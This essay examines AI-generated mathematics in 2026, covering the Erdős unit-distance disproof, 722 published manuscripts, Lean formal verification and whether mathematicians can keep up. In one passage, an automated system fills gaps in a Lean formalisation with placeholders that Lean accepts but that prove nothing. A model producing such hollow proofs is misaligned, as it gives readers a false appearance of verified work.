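In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the maximum number of pairs can grow as you add points. Park (2026) explains in *Automation Without Understanding* that the model found arrangements that exceed this limit by using ideas from algebraic number theory, a subject that people had developed for other purposes.

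On the same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified and discussed the argument, improved it, and simplified it so that other mathematicians could follow it. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had submitted it. A machine had found something that people had missed for eighty years, and experts could understand it soon afterwards.

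In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, an unreleased model worked on the solution for about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, but OpenAI denied it.

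On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who said a person who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

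Some of the manuscripts were wrong. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a Retraction Watch report that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and a representative said the company had released about half of the results without full verification. These 17 manuscripts are a small share of the 722, but they include only the problems OpenAI had found by then.

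### What a formal check guarantees

OpenAI also published versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number of formalised results at about 300. If Lean accepts a complete proof, and Lean itself works correctly, the formal statement follows from the axioms and any other assumptions the proof lists. Readers don't have to trust the machine that wrote the proof, because anyone can run the check again.

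But the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd equals 7. This is true because there are no such numbers, but it is uninformative. A mistake in a definition can make a complicated theorem empty in the same way without anyone noticing. A person who understands the subject has to read the definitions and the statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

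Park describes two attempts to formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, both of which left part of the proof unchecked. In the first, Lean's library lacked the number theory the proof needed, so the automated system filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team completed a formal proof by listing the two deepest results it relied on as assumptions. That is legitimate, because anyone can see the assumptions, but the computer checked only the steps from those results to the conclusion.

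A formal check also doesn't show whether a proof explains its result. Lean can verify both the school-algebra proof about sums of two squares, with its unexplained 2abcd, and the proof with Gaussian integers. Translating a proof into Lean can even make it harder to follow, because it must include steps that a mathematician would skip. Park still wants AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that computers can check. He accepts that a valid proof may start from false premises or address the wrong question, but thinks people can audit it more easily than a persuasive explanation in English.

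### Can mathematicians understand the new proofs?

In the days after the release, mathematicians questioned whether the manuscripts were right and complained about how they were written. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Tom's Hardware reports that other researchers found explanations that made no sense and results that had already been proved.

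More than two dozen Fields medallists had already published an open letter warning that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called for a return to science centred on human understanding. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the statement.

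These complaints don't show that any of the proofs is beyond human understanding. A badly written paper can contain a simple idea, and experts often need months or years to absorb a major proof by another person. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families, so readers had little help seeing how the model reached most of its results. The company has promised better explanations in future releases. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function for readability, and that OpenAI will fund workshops on understanding the major results.

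### A delay, or a growing number of results to trust?

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture supports the view that people need only time to understand what machines discover. So does an experiment Park describes, in which researchers trained a small neural network to do clock arithmetic, where 8 + 7 = 3 because the numbers start again after 12. When they examined the network, they found that it had learned to treat addition as rotation. Turning a clock hand 8/12 of a circle from 12 and then another 7/12 leaves it at 3. Nobody had taught the network this method, but the researchers recognised it because they already knew the mathematics of rotations and waves.

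Park draws a different lesson from the same experiment, which is that people need the right training to recognise what machines have found. He writes that "a proof is a product" but understanding is a capacity that takes years to develop. He worries that American universities are training fewer mathematicians just as machines produce more mathematics. Harvard has cut its intake of doctoral students by more than half, and George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026.

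Even if mathematicians could understand every proof that machines produce, there may be too few mathematicians to keep up. Suppose machines publish 700 proofs a year and mathematicians study 100 a year, in order of publication. They would finish the first year's proofs in year 7 and the tenth year's in year 70. They would eventually understand any given proof, but the backlog would grow by 600 every year, so they would have to take more and more results on trust.

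Mathematicians could catch up with machines if they found ideas that explained many results at once, as Gaussian integers explain infinitely many facts about sums of squares. Machines might help by finding those ideas or rewriting proofs for human readers. Mathematicians could also ignore most of the machines' results, since they don't need to understand a theorem that nobody uses. How far they fall behind therefore depends partly on choices about training, explanation and what to study.

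But study can't remove every gap. Ruelle notes that some theorems must have very long proofs compared with their statements, and connects this with the halting problem. Suppose every theorem had a proof at most a million times as long as its statement. A computer could then decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that length, and so could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for a billion, or for any limit a computer can calculate from the length of the statement.

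Some theorems have shortest proofs, from a given set of axioms, that are too long for any person to read in a lifetime. A machine could find and check some of these proofs, and people would have to trust the result, as they do with the forced checkmate in 549 moves. Adding new axioms can shorten some of the proofs, but the new system will also have theorems whose proofs are too long to read. A machine might likewise have to rely on a faster one, so this limit isn't unique to humans.

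We can't tell from the argument which theorems these are, whether mathematicians would care about any of them, or whether a particular unreadable proof has a short replacement that nobody has found.
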